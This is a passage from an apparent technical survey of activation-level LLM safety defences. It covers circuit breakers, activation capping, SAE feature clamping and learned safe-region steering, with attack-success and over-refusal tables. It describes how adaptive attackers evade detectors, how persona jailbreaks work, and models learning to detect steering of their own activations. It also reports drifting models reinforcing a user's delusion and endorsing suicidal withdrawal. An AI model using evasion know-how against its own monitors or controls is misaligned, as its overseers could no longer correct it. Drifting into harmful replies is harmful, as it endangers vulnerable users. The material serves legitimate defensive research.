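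Zou and colleagues acknowledge that attackers did not know about the probes or try to evade them, so the probes faced an easier test than rerouting did. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) found that attack success against another activation-based detector rose from a reported 0% to as much as 53.4% when the attack took the detector into account.

However, these simple probes read only one layer, and a better design might have closed the gap. The results favour rerouting in this test, but they do not show that changing activations is generally safer than using them to decide when to block. Developers can also combine the two methods, as Zou and colleagues suggest, so that a probe stops some of the answers that a circuit breaker fails to disrupt.

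Newer blockers have improved on the probes of 2024, though results still vary widely between models and attacks. In *AlignTree*, Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026) measure how far a model's activations reach along a direction associated with refusal, and combine this with the scores of several nonlinear classifiers applied to the activations. A random forest, which averages the results of many small decision trees, then determines whether to block the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the success rate of one set of stored attack prompts from 43% to 18% and of another from 14% to 9%. On the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the two rates fell from 50% to 41% and from 51% to 6%.

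AlignTree added no refusals on four sets of everyday and science questions. But those questions do not sound dangerous, so they are weak evidence of how it handles the borderline requests that cause most false positives. The main tests also used static attacks.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compares a probe that blocks answers with a correction that steers activations towards refusal. The probe scores the first few tokens of an answer and replaces the answer with a refusal if the score exceeds 0.5. Against one family of attacks on a Llama model, the probe succeeded 96.7% of the time and steering 88.3%. On a Mistral model, the probe succeeded only 62.2% of the time. The probe and steering relied on different directions, which is consistent with Sadeghi and Becker's results.

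### Harms missing from the training data

Zou and colleagues describe rerouting as independent of any particular attack because it targets harmful answers instead of the prompts that lead to them. But it still depends on which harmful answers the developer included in training. To measure this, they divided the harmful examples into six categories, trained a separate Llama-3 circuit breaker on each, and tested each circuit breaker on all six. The last column below shows each circuit breaker's average result on the five categories it wasn't trained on.

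| Training category | Attack success on the same category | Average on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| General harm | 1.9% | 9.2% |
| Misinformation | 0.6% | 19.6% |
| Illegal activities | 8.2% | 18.1% |
| Harassment | 0.0% | 25.5% |
| Cybercrime | 4.4% | 48.6% |
| Chemical and biological | 1.6% | 50.8% |

Circuit breakers trained on narrow technical categories transferred worst to other categories. When a circuit breaker was trained only on cybercrime, attacks succeeded on 51.2% of chemical and biological requests and 80.1% of misinformation requests. Training on general harm worked much better, but attacks still succeeded on 20.6% of chemical and biological requests, compared with 1.6% when training included that category.

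Transfer was better on Mistral, where the average on the other five categories was 19.4% after training on cybercrime and 25.0% after training on chemical and biological harm. Training on broad categories still protected against narrow ones better than the reverse.

These results matter most for a developer who cares about one severe danger, such as biological weapons. Training on that danger alone may protect against it but give almost no protection against other harms. Training on many other harms is a poor substitute for examples of the severe one. Zou and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with probes, which could have similar gaps because they learn from the same examples.

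### Harmless answers that rerouting spoils

Rerouting raised over-refusal on WildChat from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3. Out of 500 requests, that is 7 more spoiled answers for Mistral and 20 more for Llama-3. These counts are small, but in the first section's example of 1,000,000 requests, an increase of 4 percentage points would spoil about 40,000 more answers to harmless requests.

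Circuit breakers do worse on borderline requests. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the released circuit breakers on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. The original Llama-3 answered 92.0% of them, while the circuit-breaker version answered 52.4%. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, both models scored about 86%. But XSTest was part of the circuit breaker's retain set, so its good score may show only that training protected those particular questions.

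When Yousefpour and colleagues retrained the circuit breaker on their own data, it answered 89.2% of the jailbreak-like prompts, and the average success rate of attacks against it rose only from 8.0% to 8.6%. Much of the over-refusal therefore came from the choice of training examples rather than from rerouting itself.

RepBend keeps activations on safe text close to the original and pushes those on unsafe text away. It also adds a loss term that draws the activations for unsafe prompts together, so that the model refuses consistently instead of producing random text. In its developers' tests across eight sets of attacks, the average attack success rate was 3.1% on Llama-3 and 3.3% on Mistral, compared with 8.0% to 19.2% for the released and retrained circuit breakers. On Llama-3, RepBend answered 89.2% of the harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, the same as the retrained circuit breaker.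 However, it is sensitive to its settings and still produces gibberish in some cases.

Retraining on more attacks can increase over-refusal. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added multi-turn examples to the harmful set. On Llama-3, this cut the success rate of one multi-turn attack from 58.5% to 16.5%, but raised over-refusal on a test of harmless prompts from 13.7% to 52.0%. They found that the activations for borderline questions, such as one about how a drug damages the body, lay among those for harmful requests, so rerouting the harmful activations also disrupted the borderline ones.

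They responded by adding a third loss that pushes the activations for refusals and those for borderline harmless answers toward right angles with each other. Attack success stayed at 16.5% and over-refusal fell to 28.7%, still about twice the original model's rate. This supports their explanation that the boundary was in the wrong place. The original losses specify how each activation should relate to its own earlier value, but not how harmful and harmless activations should relate to each other.

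Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*. They replace the rerouting loss with a triplet loss, which compares two distances. For a harmful example, let p be the average of the retrained model's harmful activations. The loss is

ReLU(d(h′,p) − d(h′,h) + m),

where d is a distance and m is a margin. It reaches zero only when h′ is closer to the new harmful average than to its own old value by at least m. If the distances are 3 and 4 and the margin is 2, the loss is 1 and training continues. A matching loss keeps harmless activations near their old values and away from the harmful average. Simko and colleagues report that this improved on earlier defences of the same kind, lowering the success of attacks on Llama-3's numerical inputs from 29% to 5%.

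A model that no longer works can still have a low attack success rate. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem by counting garbled answers to harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts. The researchers retrained the earlier defences and tested them on attacks developed against other models. The released Llama-3 circuit breaker scores differently from the one they retrained, so their figures apply to one training run, not to circuit breakers in general.

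| Defence | Llama-3: attack success | Llama-3: garbled harmless answers | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: garbled harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 77.1% | 1.0% | 22.1% |
| RepBend | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 10.0% |
| Triplet loss | 0.1% | 28.4% | 1.8% | 33.6% |
| AnchorRep | 1.1% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |

The usual measure of over-refusal did not detect the damage, because it identifies refusals by certain phrases and garbled answers contain none of them. With circuit breakers, Llama-3's measured refusal rate on these prompts fell by 48.6 percentage points, which could be mistaken for a large improvement. General tests also showed little damage, with the MT-Bench score falling by only 0.18 points.

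AnchorRep avoids garbled output by training the model to move its activations on harmful prompts towards a refusal direction. It also makes the pattern of these activations less similar to the pattern in another, frozen model, and uses a further loss to keep harmless activations in place. This is closer to moving an activation into a safe region, but the change happens during training, whereas Barrier Steering makes it while the model runs. AnchorRep's low attack success rates in the table also come from attackers who never tested their prompts on the defended model. Attackers who could work directly on the numerical inputs of two defended models with 14 billion parameters succeeded 40% to 88% of the time.

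### What users and operators can see

A user who receives a garbled answer at least knows that something went wrong, but does not know that a safeguard caused it and may blame a software fault. Zou and colleagues observed that models sometimes began a harmful answer and then switched to meaningless text before revealing anything dangerous.

An operator can see the break more clearly by examining the model's activations. Zou and colleagues compared the activations of the original and rerouted models token by token. They remained similar at layer 5. From layer 10, the first layer where training applied the rerouting loss, their cosine similarity dropped sharply, in some cases before the model had generated a word. The activation vectors at layer 20 also became much longer. An operator can measure this length from the rerouted model alone, but measuring the cosine similarity requires running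 the original model alongside it.

Zou and colleagues therefore suggest adding a probe that detects when a circuit breaker has activated. The system could then stop and tell the user that it considers the request harmful and cannot continue, instead of producing gibberish. The operator could also count how often the circuit breaker activates, including on harmless requests. This would in effect turn the circuit breaker into a blocker with an unusually clear signal, but it would still miss attacks that never trigger the circuit breaker.

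AnchorRep creates a subtler problem. Wertheizer and colleagues found that the defended models often responded to harmful requests with fluent text that contained nothing usable, such as a description of an invented device. They call this hollow compliance. It could waste an attacker's time because the answer looks like a success. The automated judge also counted some of these answers as successful attacks until people read them. If a harmless request drew such an answer, an operator who counted only refusals or garbled text would miss it. AnchorRep's MT-Bench scores fell by at most 0.09 points, so hollow answers are probably rare in ordinary conversations. However, MT-Bench contains few borderline requests, where hollow answers would be most likely.

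## Clamping activations to a normal range

Clamping edits activations while a model runs and leaves its weights unchanged, unlike circuit breakers, which build their correction into the weights during training. It forces one component of an activation to a set value or keeps it within a set limit. The best-known version, activation capping, applies the half-space projection from the first section to a direction that measures whether a model is behaving like its usual self. Other researchers clamp directions they find with a tool called a sparse autoencoder.

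### Finding the Assistant Axis

A language model first learns to continue many kinds of text, and so to imitate many kinds of speakers. Developers then train it to answer as one character, a helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* examines whether a model's activations show how far it has moved from that character. It covers three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

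They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. For each role, they wrote five instructions to play it and combined each with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. Another language model judged how fully each response played the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the responses for each role, and did the same for 1,200 responses in which the model behaved normally. At each layer, the Assistant Axis is the average activation for the normal responses minus the average for the fully played roles. The vector v is this axis scaled to length one. A high value of ⟨h,v⟩ means the model is acting like the Assistant, and a low value means it is acting like someone else.

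The researchers also computed the direction along which the roles differ most, without specifying which character was the default. This direction was similar to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Reviewers and consultants are at one end, and ghosts and bards are at the other.

However, distance from the Assistant only roughly predicts harmful answers. When the researchers put a model into a role and then asked it harmful questions, its position on the axis correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, so a limit on this axis restrains both, even though the demon gave more harmful answers.

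### The update and its threshold

Activation capping replaces each activation h with

h − v · min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0),

where τ is the threshold. The minimum is zero when h is already in the safe region, and otherwise it is the shortfall with a minus sign.

For example, let v = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), which has length one, and let τ = 6. The activation h = (3, 0, 3) gives ⟨h,v⟩ = 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. The minimum of 3 − 6 and 0 is −3, so the update adds 3v = (2, 2, 1) and produces (5, 2, 4). Its inner product with v is 10/3 + 4/3 + 4/3 = 6, which equals τ.

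The name is confusing because this "cap" is a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) applies the same method to models that game the checks on their work, but calls a maximum a cap and a minimum a floor. It uses caps to suppress unwanted reasoning and floors to add missing reasoning.

*The Assistant Axis* caps several neighbouring layers at once, each with its own axis and threshold, because capping a single layer of Qwen or Llama did little. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. The paper sets the thresholds using the projections of 912,000 responses per model, some from the default Assistant and some from other characters. It tests the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these projections, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability.

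The threshold is also close to the average for default Assistant responses. If ordinary responses are spread evenly around that average, about half fall below the threshold, and the cap shifts their activations slightly. The cap therefore probably edits a large share of ordinary activations, though it may have little effect on most answers. Anthropic, which supported the research through a fellowship programme, describes capping as a light intervention that leaves most behaviour alone.

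### Results on persona jailbreaks

The main test used 1,100 jailbreaks across 44 categories of harm. Each told the model to play a character who would willingly help with something harmful. Without a defence, 65.3% to 88.5% of the jailbreaks succeeded, depending on the model. Without the character, the models gave harmful answers to the same questions only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time.

With the best settings, capping cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%, or by roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary of the research. Given the range of success rates without a defense, a 60% cut would leave 26% to 35% of all attempts successful, and a 50% cut would leave 33% to 44%. A blocker that let this many attempts succeed would be hard to justify as the only safeguard against a severe harm.

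Clamping caused no overall loss on benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly raised a score. But the researchers chose the settings based on results from these same benchmarks and jailbreaks, so results on a fresh test could be somewhat worse. None of the four benchmarks tests role-play or fiction, where a limit on playing characters would do the most damage. Requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved models furthest from the Assistant persona.

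When the researchers steered models towards the Assistant by a constant amount, most of the answers that changed were redirections, and refusals rose only slightly. For example, when asked how to disrupt businesses, Llama, playing an eco-extremist, suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. Correction is meant to produce answers like this, but not every redirection was fully safe. Qwen, playing a human trafficker, answered a question about choosing victims with bland recruitment advice that still mentioned identifying vulnerable people.

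All these attacks were static, taken from a dataset that other researchers built in 2023. An adaptive attacker would look for harmful answers that the model gives while it still resembles the Assistant, and one of the paper's conversations suggests that such answers exist. Qwen began by playing an information broker who helps with insider trading, which put its activations far from the Assistant. Several harmless requests for explanations brought them back into the normal range, but Qwen still answered the next harmful question, about obtaining a fake passport, in half of the runs. The normal range therefore includes states in which Qwen helps with a crime, much as Defense-GAN's set of natural images included some that the classifier mislabelled.

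Strengthening a correction helps only up to a point. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), amplifying a refusal direction only halved the success of role-play attacks, and amplifying it further produced degenerate text. Raising refusal while suppressing a separate persona direction worked better, but on Mistral-7B it lowered attack success only from 86.0% to 51.0%. This correction was applied only when a detector flagged a prompt, and the detector never flagged harmless prompts with edgy wording, so over-refusal did not rise. On Falcon-Mamba, which has a different architecture, attack success fell to 17.5%. In the two models with the standard transformer architecture, the refusal and persona directions were similar (cosine similarities of 0.58 to 0.82), so raising one and lowering the other partly cancelled out.

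The same experiments contradict one argument for capping. Persona suppression worked only when the correction was the same size for every token. When the size depended on each token's activation, as in capping, it overcorrected a transformer. The models and directions differ from those in *The Assistant Axis*, so the best form of correction may have to be found separately for each model.

### Conversations that drift without an attacker

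The case for capping is stronger in conversations where nobody is attacking the model. *The Assistant Axis* tested models in conversations of up to 15 turns, with three other language models playing the human users. Each combination of models had 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models mostly stayed in the Assistant's range during coding and writing help, but they drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

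The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but it hardly predicted the change from the previous turn. A model therefore seems to drift mainly because of what the user keeps saying, and only slightly on its own. Practical questions brought a model back, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved it away.

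In one case study, a simulated user came to believe that they were awakening Qwen's consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, a user in distress withdrew from other people and then hinted at suicide, and Llama endorsed the idea of leaving the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with activation capping on, Qwen hedged about its consciousness and stopped reinforcing the delusion, and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

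Blocking is poorly suited to these conversations. Many of the messages contain no harmful request for a classifier to flag, and the harm builds up in the model's replies. If a classifier did flag a user's mention of suicide, a bare refusal would cut off someone who needs a careful answer. Capping kept the conversations going and changed their tone. However, the only evidence is a few replayed conversations with simulated users, and the researchers do not claim that the capped replies were the best possible.

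Models may also drift more when coding than the 15-turn conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift in long coding-agent sessions across 23 models from ten organisations. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Compressing the conversation history did not reliably reset them, but a single anchoring step largely restored the usual assistant manner. An occasional reset is simpler to run than a lasting cap, so it would be preferable if both worked equally well, but nobody has yet compared them on the distressing conversations above.

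### A threshold that fits only English

The thresholds in these experiments came from English responses. In November 2026, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* tested whether they suit other languages. Its researchers translated 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions into 30 languages and extracted a separate axis from Qwen3-32B for each language.

The other languages' axes had cosine similarities to the English axis ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. Two independent extractions of the English axis had a similarity of 0.969, and two of the Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.886, so random variation explains little of the difference between languages. Languages with less text on the web generally had axes less like the English one.

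The researchers then took the average activation of Qwen's default responses in each language, projected it onto the English axis at layers 46 to 53, and subtracted the English threshold. The result was above zero for English and below zero for all 30 other languages, so the cap would alter typical answers to ordinary questions in those languages. It would shift activations furthest in the languages with the least web text.

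In the first section's terms, these are false positives on a huge scale, and they affect people who may already get worse answers. It is less clear how much they would harm the answers, because the study measured positions, not the quality of capped responses. Some of the extra push could be useful, because persona jailbreaks succeed more often in languages with little web text, where the default state already lies closer to the role-playing end.

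The obvious fix is to set a separate threshold for each language. Giving each language its own axis seems less urgent. The researchers ran a persona jailbreak in nine languages and steered the model towards the Assistant by a constant amount. At the strongest setting, the share of responses that gave clear harmful help fell from 51.1% to 22.9%. Each language's own axis did slightly better than the English one, but the difference was statistically clear at only one steering strength, where it was 1.8 percentage points.

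Even with a local threshold, harmful responses would be harder to separate from normal ones in languages with little web text. After adjusting for the overall size of the activations, the most harmful responses lay 0.080 from the default state in languages with the most web text, but only 0.057 in those with the least. When normal and harmful behaviour lie closer together, any threshold has to alter more harmless answers or let more harmful ones through. These distances come from only eight languages, and the study relied on machine translation and on language models as judges, both of which may be less accurate in languages with little web text.

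### Clamping features from a sparse autoencoder

The Assistant Axis gives a developer one broad direction. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, offers thousands of narrower ones. It is a small network that learns to rewrite the activations of one layer as a sum of directions:

h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction of length one, and each number fᵢ, called a feature, measures how strongly that direction is present. The vector b is a constant, and ε is the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. Training keeps ε small while penalising the number of features active at once, so only a few are active on any token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as philosophy or a refusal.

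To clamp a feature, a developer replaces fᵢ with a chosen value c and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged, which moves the activation by (c − fᵢ)vᵢ. If the feature is at 0 and the clamp is 12, the activation moves by 12vᵢ. A fixed clamp moves every activation whose feature is not already at c, including those on harmless requests, whereas a cap leaves values within an acceptable range unchanged.

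O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, showed how much damage that can do. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They looked for features behind refusal among those active while the model refused a single dangerous request, and tested the candidates by clamping them to a high value. They then clamped the most effective one to 10 or 12 on every request. Their results table also includes a plain written instruction to consider safety. All figures are percentages.

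| Measure | No change | Written safety instruction | Feature clamped to 10 | Feature clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Multi-turn attack success | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| Harmless prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

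The clamp made the model refuse far more harmful prompts, but when set to 12, it also made the model refuse two-thirds of the harmless ones and lose more than half its mathematical ability. The written instruction worked better against multi-turn attacks and barely reduced the model's general ability.

The clamped model's test scores dropped because it gave more wrong answers, not because it over-refused. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on those tests. On multiple-choice questions, the model became strongly biased toward option C. Clamping a feature for Western philosophy could do even more damage, so the problem was constant clamping rather than refusal specifically. A test on Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar trade-off. O'Brien and colleagues recommended clamping only when a classifier judges a prompt unsafe or is unsure about it.

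### Switching the clamp on with a detector

Later researchers followed that advice, first in unlearning, which aims to stop a model from using particular knowledge, such as biology relevant to weapons. An early method clamped a feature wherever it was active on a token, whatever the rest of the text was about. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) found that at most 19% of the features ever reached exactly zero across the whole dataset, so a clamp triggered by any activity acts far too often. With a higher trigger threshold, clamping matched RMU, a leading method that retrains the weights, at both removing harmful knowledge and keeping the rest.

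Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, use a detector to decide whether to clamp. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, first selects about 20 features that are much more active on dangerous texts than on ordinary ones. For each new text, it computes the share of tokens on which at least one of these features is active. In a 40-token question with 10 such tokens, the share is 25%. If the share exceeds a threshold, the method sets all the selected features to a large negative value on every token, and otherwise it changes nothing.

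The test used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B and multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology that the original model always answered correctly. The baseline score is therefore 100%, and guessing would give 25%.

| Method | Hazardous biology (lower is better) | General knowledge (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping wherever a feature is active | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
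| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% |

The detector accounts for much of the gain. Without it, a strong clamp still removed the hazardous knowledge but lowered general scores, because the clamp acted on every text that activated the features.

However, the general questions in this test covered history, computer science, geography and ageing, but not ordinary biology, where false positives are most likely. A second test came closer to the difficulty of separating related knowledge, because the model had to forget the Harry Potter books but keep what it knew from a fan encyclopedia about them. Knowledge of the books fell by 94.7%, while knowledge of the encyclopedia rose by 5.2%.

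Muhamed and colleagues usually set the threshold at the 95th percentile of ordinary text, so about 5% of such text triggers the clamp. In the first section's example of 1,000,000 requests, that would be about 50,000 harmless ones, though real traffic would differ from the calibration text. These false alarms are also worse than mistaken refusals, because a score near 25% means the model is close to guessing, and a biology student whose question triggers the clamp could get a confident wrong answer.

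The method also partly withstood relearning, in which an attacker with access to a provider's training service retrains the model on the forgotten material. The knowledge slowly came back when the clamp was active only while the model answered questions, but scores stayed near chance for about seven passes through the material when the clamp was also active during retraining. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks disguise a model's activations, but argue that these are harder without access to the model's internals. A prompt that avoids the selected features would get past the detector, as it would a blocking probe.

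*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compares a plain harmful request with the same request inside a jailbreak and selects the features that change. On all four models tested, steering these features balanced safety and usefulness better than steering ordinary activation directions. The main drawback was weaker instruction following, which is milder than the collapse in Phi-3 Mini's math performance but still affects everyday use.

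Whether the safeguard helps can depend on which feature is steered. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering a well-chosen feature gave the highest refusal rates on unsafe prompts. Steering a random feature brought refusals close to zero on both safe and unsafe prompts, which made the model less safe than it was without steering.

### What users, operators and the model can notice

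A clamp is easier for an operator to inspect than a circuit breaker because it has a named direction and a numerical threshold. Anthropic and Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring model features, have a public demonstration that shows a model's position on the Assistant Axis during a chat, with and without capping.

O'Brien and colleagues note that a feature's description may be accurate about when the feature is active but not predict what clamping it does. Muhamed and colleagues warn that a developer who misinterprets a feature could remove valuable knowledge or leave harmful knowledge in place. They still got good results from 20 features chosen only by their descriptions, so descriptions can be useful as long as someone tests the effect of clamping.

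Users of an ordinary service do not see that activations are being clamped. A novelist may notice only that a villain has become polite, and a Swahili speaker may notice only that the answers have become slightly worse.

A model may be able to detect changes to its own activations. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report when someone had added a concept's direction to their activations, and to name the concept. They trained on 500 concepts and tested on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the additions and named the concept in 71.2% of cases. None of the models reported an addition when their activations were unaltered. Before this training, the seven models detected between 0% and 8.1% of the additions.

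The detection skill transferred to directions similar to those in training, but detection of very different ones was close to zero. It also did not protect the models from steering. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions followed the steering more often than the originals, by 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points. The training also weakened safety. Even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, up from 1% before.

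These experiments did not test capping, which should be harder for a model to notice because it moves an activation only as far as the threshold. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was near zero for weak additions and above 90% once they were about twice as strong. A model might therefore miss a cap that makes small corrections but would more easily detect a clamp that forces a feature to an extreme value, at least if it had been trained on similar directions.

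## Moving activations into a learned safe set

Activation capping limits an activation in a single direction, which may miss many harmful answers because they vary. Two newer methods learn the safe region from labelled examples and correct any activation that falls outside it. SaP (Safety Polytope) learns many flat boundaries, while BarrierSteer, the method in *Barrier Steering*, learns a few curved ones.

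### Many flat boundaries

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, collected activations from layer 20 of a model while it answered attack prompts. If an answer was harmful, they labelled all its tokens unsafe. A small network g, the concept encoder, turns each activation h into a list of 16,384 numbers, z = g(h). SaP then learns K constraints on z. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), a follow-up paper, defines the safe region as every z for which

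⟨φₖ,z⟩ ≤ ξₖ for all k from 1 to K.

The vector φₖ is the direction of constraint k, and ξₖ is its threshold. Each constraint is a half-space, as in the first section, but the inequality is reversed because φₖ points towards harm. The region where all the half-spaces overlap is a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Training pushes safe examples inside every boundary and each unsafe example outside at least one.

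If the model produces an activation h₀ outside this region, SaP looks for the replacement h that solves

minimise ‖h₀ − h‖₁ subject to ⟨φₖ,g(h)⟩ ≤ ξₖ for all k,

where ‖h₀ − h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes to all the coordinates. With one constraint, no encoder and ordinary distance, this is activation capping.

Multiple constraints make correction harder because fixing one violation can cause another. Suppose a point (x, y) is safe when x ≤ 0 and y ≤ x. The point (2, 1) violates only the first constraint. Moving it to (0, 1) fixes that but violates the second, and the nearest point that satisfies both is (0, 0). Chen and colleagues approximate the nearest safe point by taking 100 small gradient steps to reduce a penalty on both distance and violations, so the result can end up slightly outside the safe region.

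Between 20 and 30 constraints were enough for the three models tested. Some constraints specialised without labels for types of harm. One responded mainly to kidnapping and another to bullying, though others responded to several topics. Logging which constraint an answer broke would give an operator more information than a single danger score.

### Correcting and blocking with the same detector

Chen and colleagues also compared correction with blocking using the same polytope, a comparison that most research on correction lacks. They either corrected an unsafe activation or blocked the answer by replacing the current token with "Sorry". The table gives percentages, and the static column averages their results for eight attacks.

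| Model | Response to a flag | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 7.0 | 60 | 45.8 |
| | Correct | under 0.1 | 2 | 45.7 |
| | Block | under 0.1 | 0 | 44.6 |
| Ministral-8B | None | 50.2 | 100 | 63.4 |
| | Correct | 1.7 | 14 | 63.3 |
| | Block | 0.2 | 0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | None | 18.5 | 100 | 52.7 |
| | Correct | 0.8 | 100 | 52.7 |
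| | Block | 1.7 | 90 | 51.2 |

On Ministral, blocking stopped every adaptive attack but lowered the MMLU score almost to the 25% expected from guessing. The detector must therefore have flagged a large share of ordinary exam questions. Correction used the same detector and barely lowered the score, but let 14% of adaptive attacks through. This is good evidence that correction can do less damage than blocking when a detector raises many false alarms.

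Chen and colleagues did not test a blocker with a higher threshold, which would have refused fewer exam questions. Multiple-choice questions are also a lenient test, because a small shift in an activation may not change which letter the model picks. Although correction spared the harmless questions, Ministral's corrected answers under attack were often incoherent, so correction did not reliably turn harmful requests into useful answers.

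The experiments also confirmed that an accurate detector can work poorly for correcting activations. An ordinary neural network classified Ministral's activations with 92.9% accuracy, slightly above the polytope's 90.8%. But when Chen and colleagues used that network to steer the model, static attacks succeeded 43.6% of the time on average, compared with 1.7% with SaP.

### Curved boundaries and control barrier functions

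Like the filters on AI agents' actions in a later section, BarrierSteer uses a control barrier function, a tool that engineers use to keep robots and vehicles within safe limits. The function, b, gives every state a score that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The system may move towards the boundary, but the closer it gets, the more slowly the score may fall, just as a driver slows down when approaching a wall. At the boundary, the score must not fall at all, and outside, it must rise.

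Tran and colleagues treat a model's activations on successive tokens as the positions of a moving object. Let hₜ₋₁ be the activation for the previous token and hₜ the one for the current token, so the model's own step is hₜ − hₜ₋₁. If any score at hₜ is negative, BarrierSteer looks for the step u that solves

minimise ‖u − (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)‖² subject to ⟨∇bₖ(hₜ),u⟩ + αbₖ(hₜ) ≥ 0 for all k.

It then replaces hₜ with hₜ₋₁ + u. The functions b₁ to b_K are the learned barriers. The gradient ∇bₖ(hₜ) points in the direction that raises score k fastest, so its inner product with u estimates how much the step raises that score. The positive number α sets the strength of the correction.

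The first section's half-space gives a simple barrier, b(h) = ⟨h,v⟩ − τ, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 2. The activation hₜ = (1, 0.5) has a score b(hₜ) of −1, so with α = 0.1 the step must raise the score by at least 0.1. If the previous activation was (2, 1.5), with a score of 0.4, the model's step to hₜ is (−1, −1), which lowers the score by 1.4. BarrierSteer adds 1.5v to that step, which gives u = (−0.1, 0.2) and a new activation of (1.9, 1.7), with a score of 0.5. Projection would have moved hₜ only to the boundary, at (1.6, 1.3).

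Now suppose the previous activation was (0.5, 0.5), with a score of −1.3. The model's own step raises the score by 0.3, so BarrierSteer changes nothing, even though hₜ is still outside the safe region. The constraint controls which way the activations move and does not require them to enter the safe region in one step.

In the main tests, BarrierSteer uses four barriers, each a five-layer neural network. It merges them into one score,

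B(h) = −(1/κ) ln(exp(−κb₁(h)) + … + exp(−κb_K(h))),

where κ is a positive number. B is always below the lowest of the separate scores, so if B is at least zero, all of them are too. For two scores of 1 and 2 with κ = 1, B is about 0.69. A larger κ brings B closer to the lowest score.

With only one constraint left, a formula gives the correction directly, as in capping. BarrierSteer took 2.40 milliseconds to correct a token, which was 79 times faster than SaP with its usual 100 gradient steps (190.67 milliseconds) and 58 times faster than SaP with one step (139.97 milliseconds). The difference is smaller for complete answers, because most of the time goes to running the model. One set of answers took 35 seconds without a defence, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP.

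### Results on four model families

Tran and colleagues trained the barriers on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench and tested them on 80 others. They used nine attacks to produce both training and test prompts, and a tenth, adaptive attack only in testing. Each cell below gives the percentage without a defence and then with BarrierSteer.

| Model | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Over-refusal (XSTest) | MMLU | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
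|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70.0 → 53.0 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74.0 → 19.6 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72.0 → 1.6 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62.0 → 24.8 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

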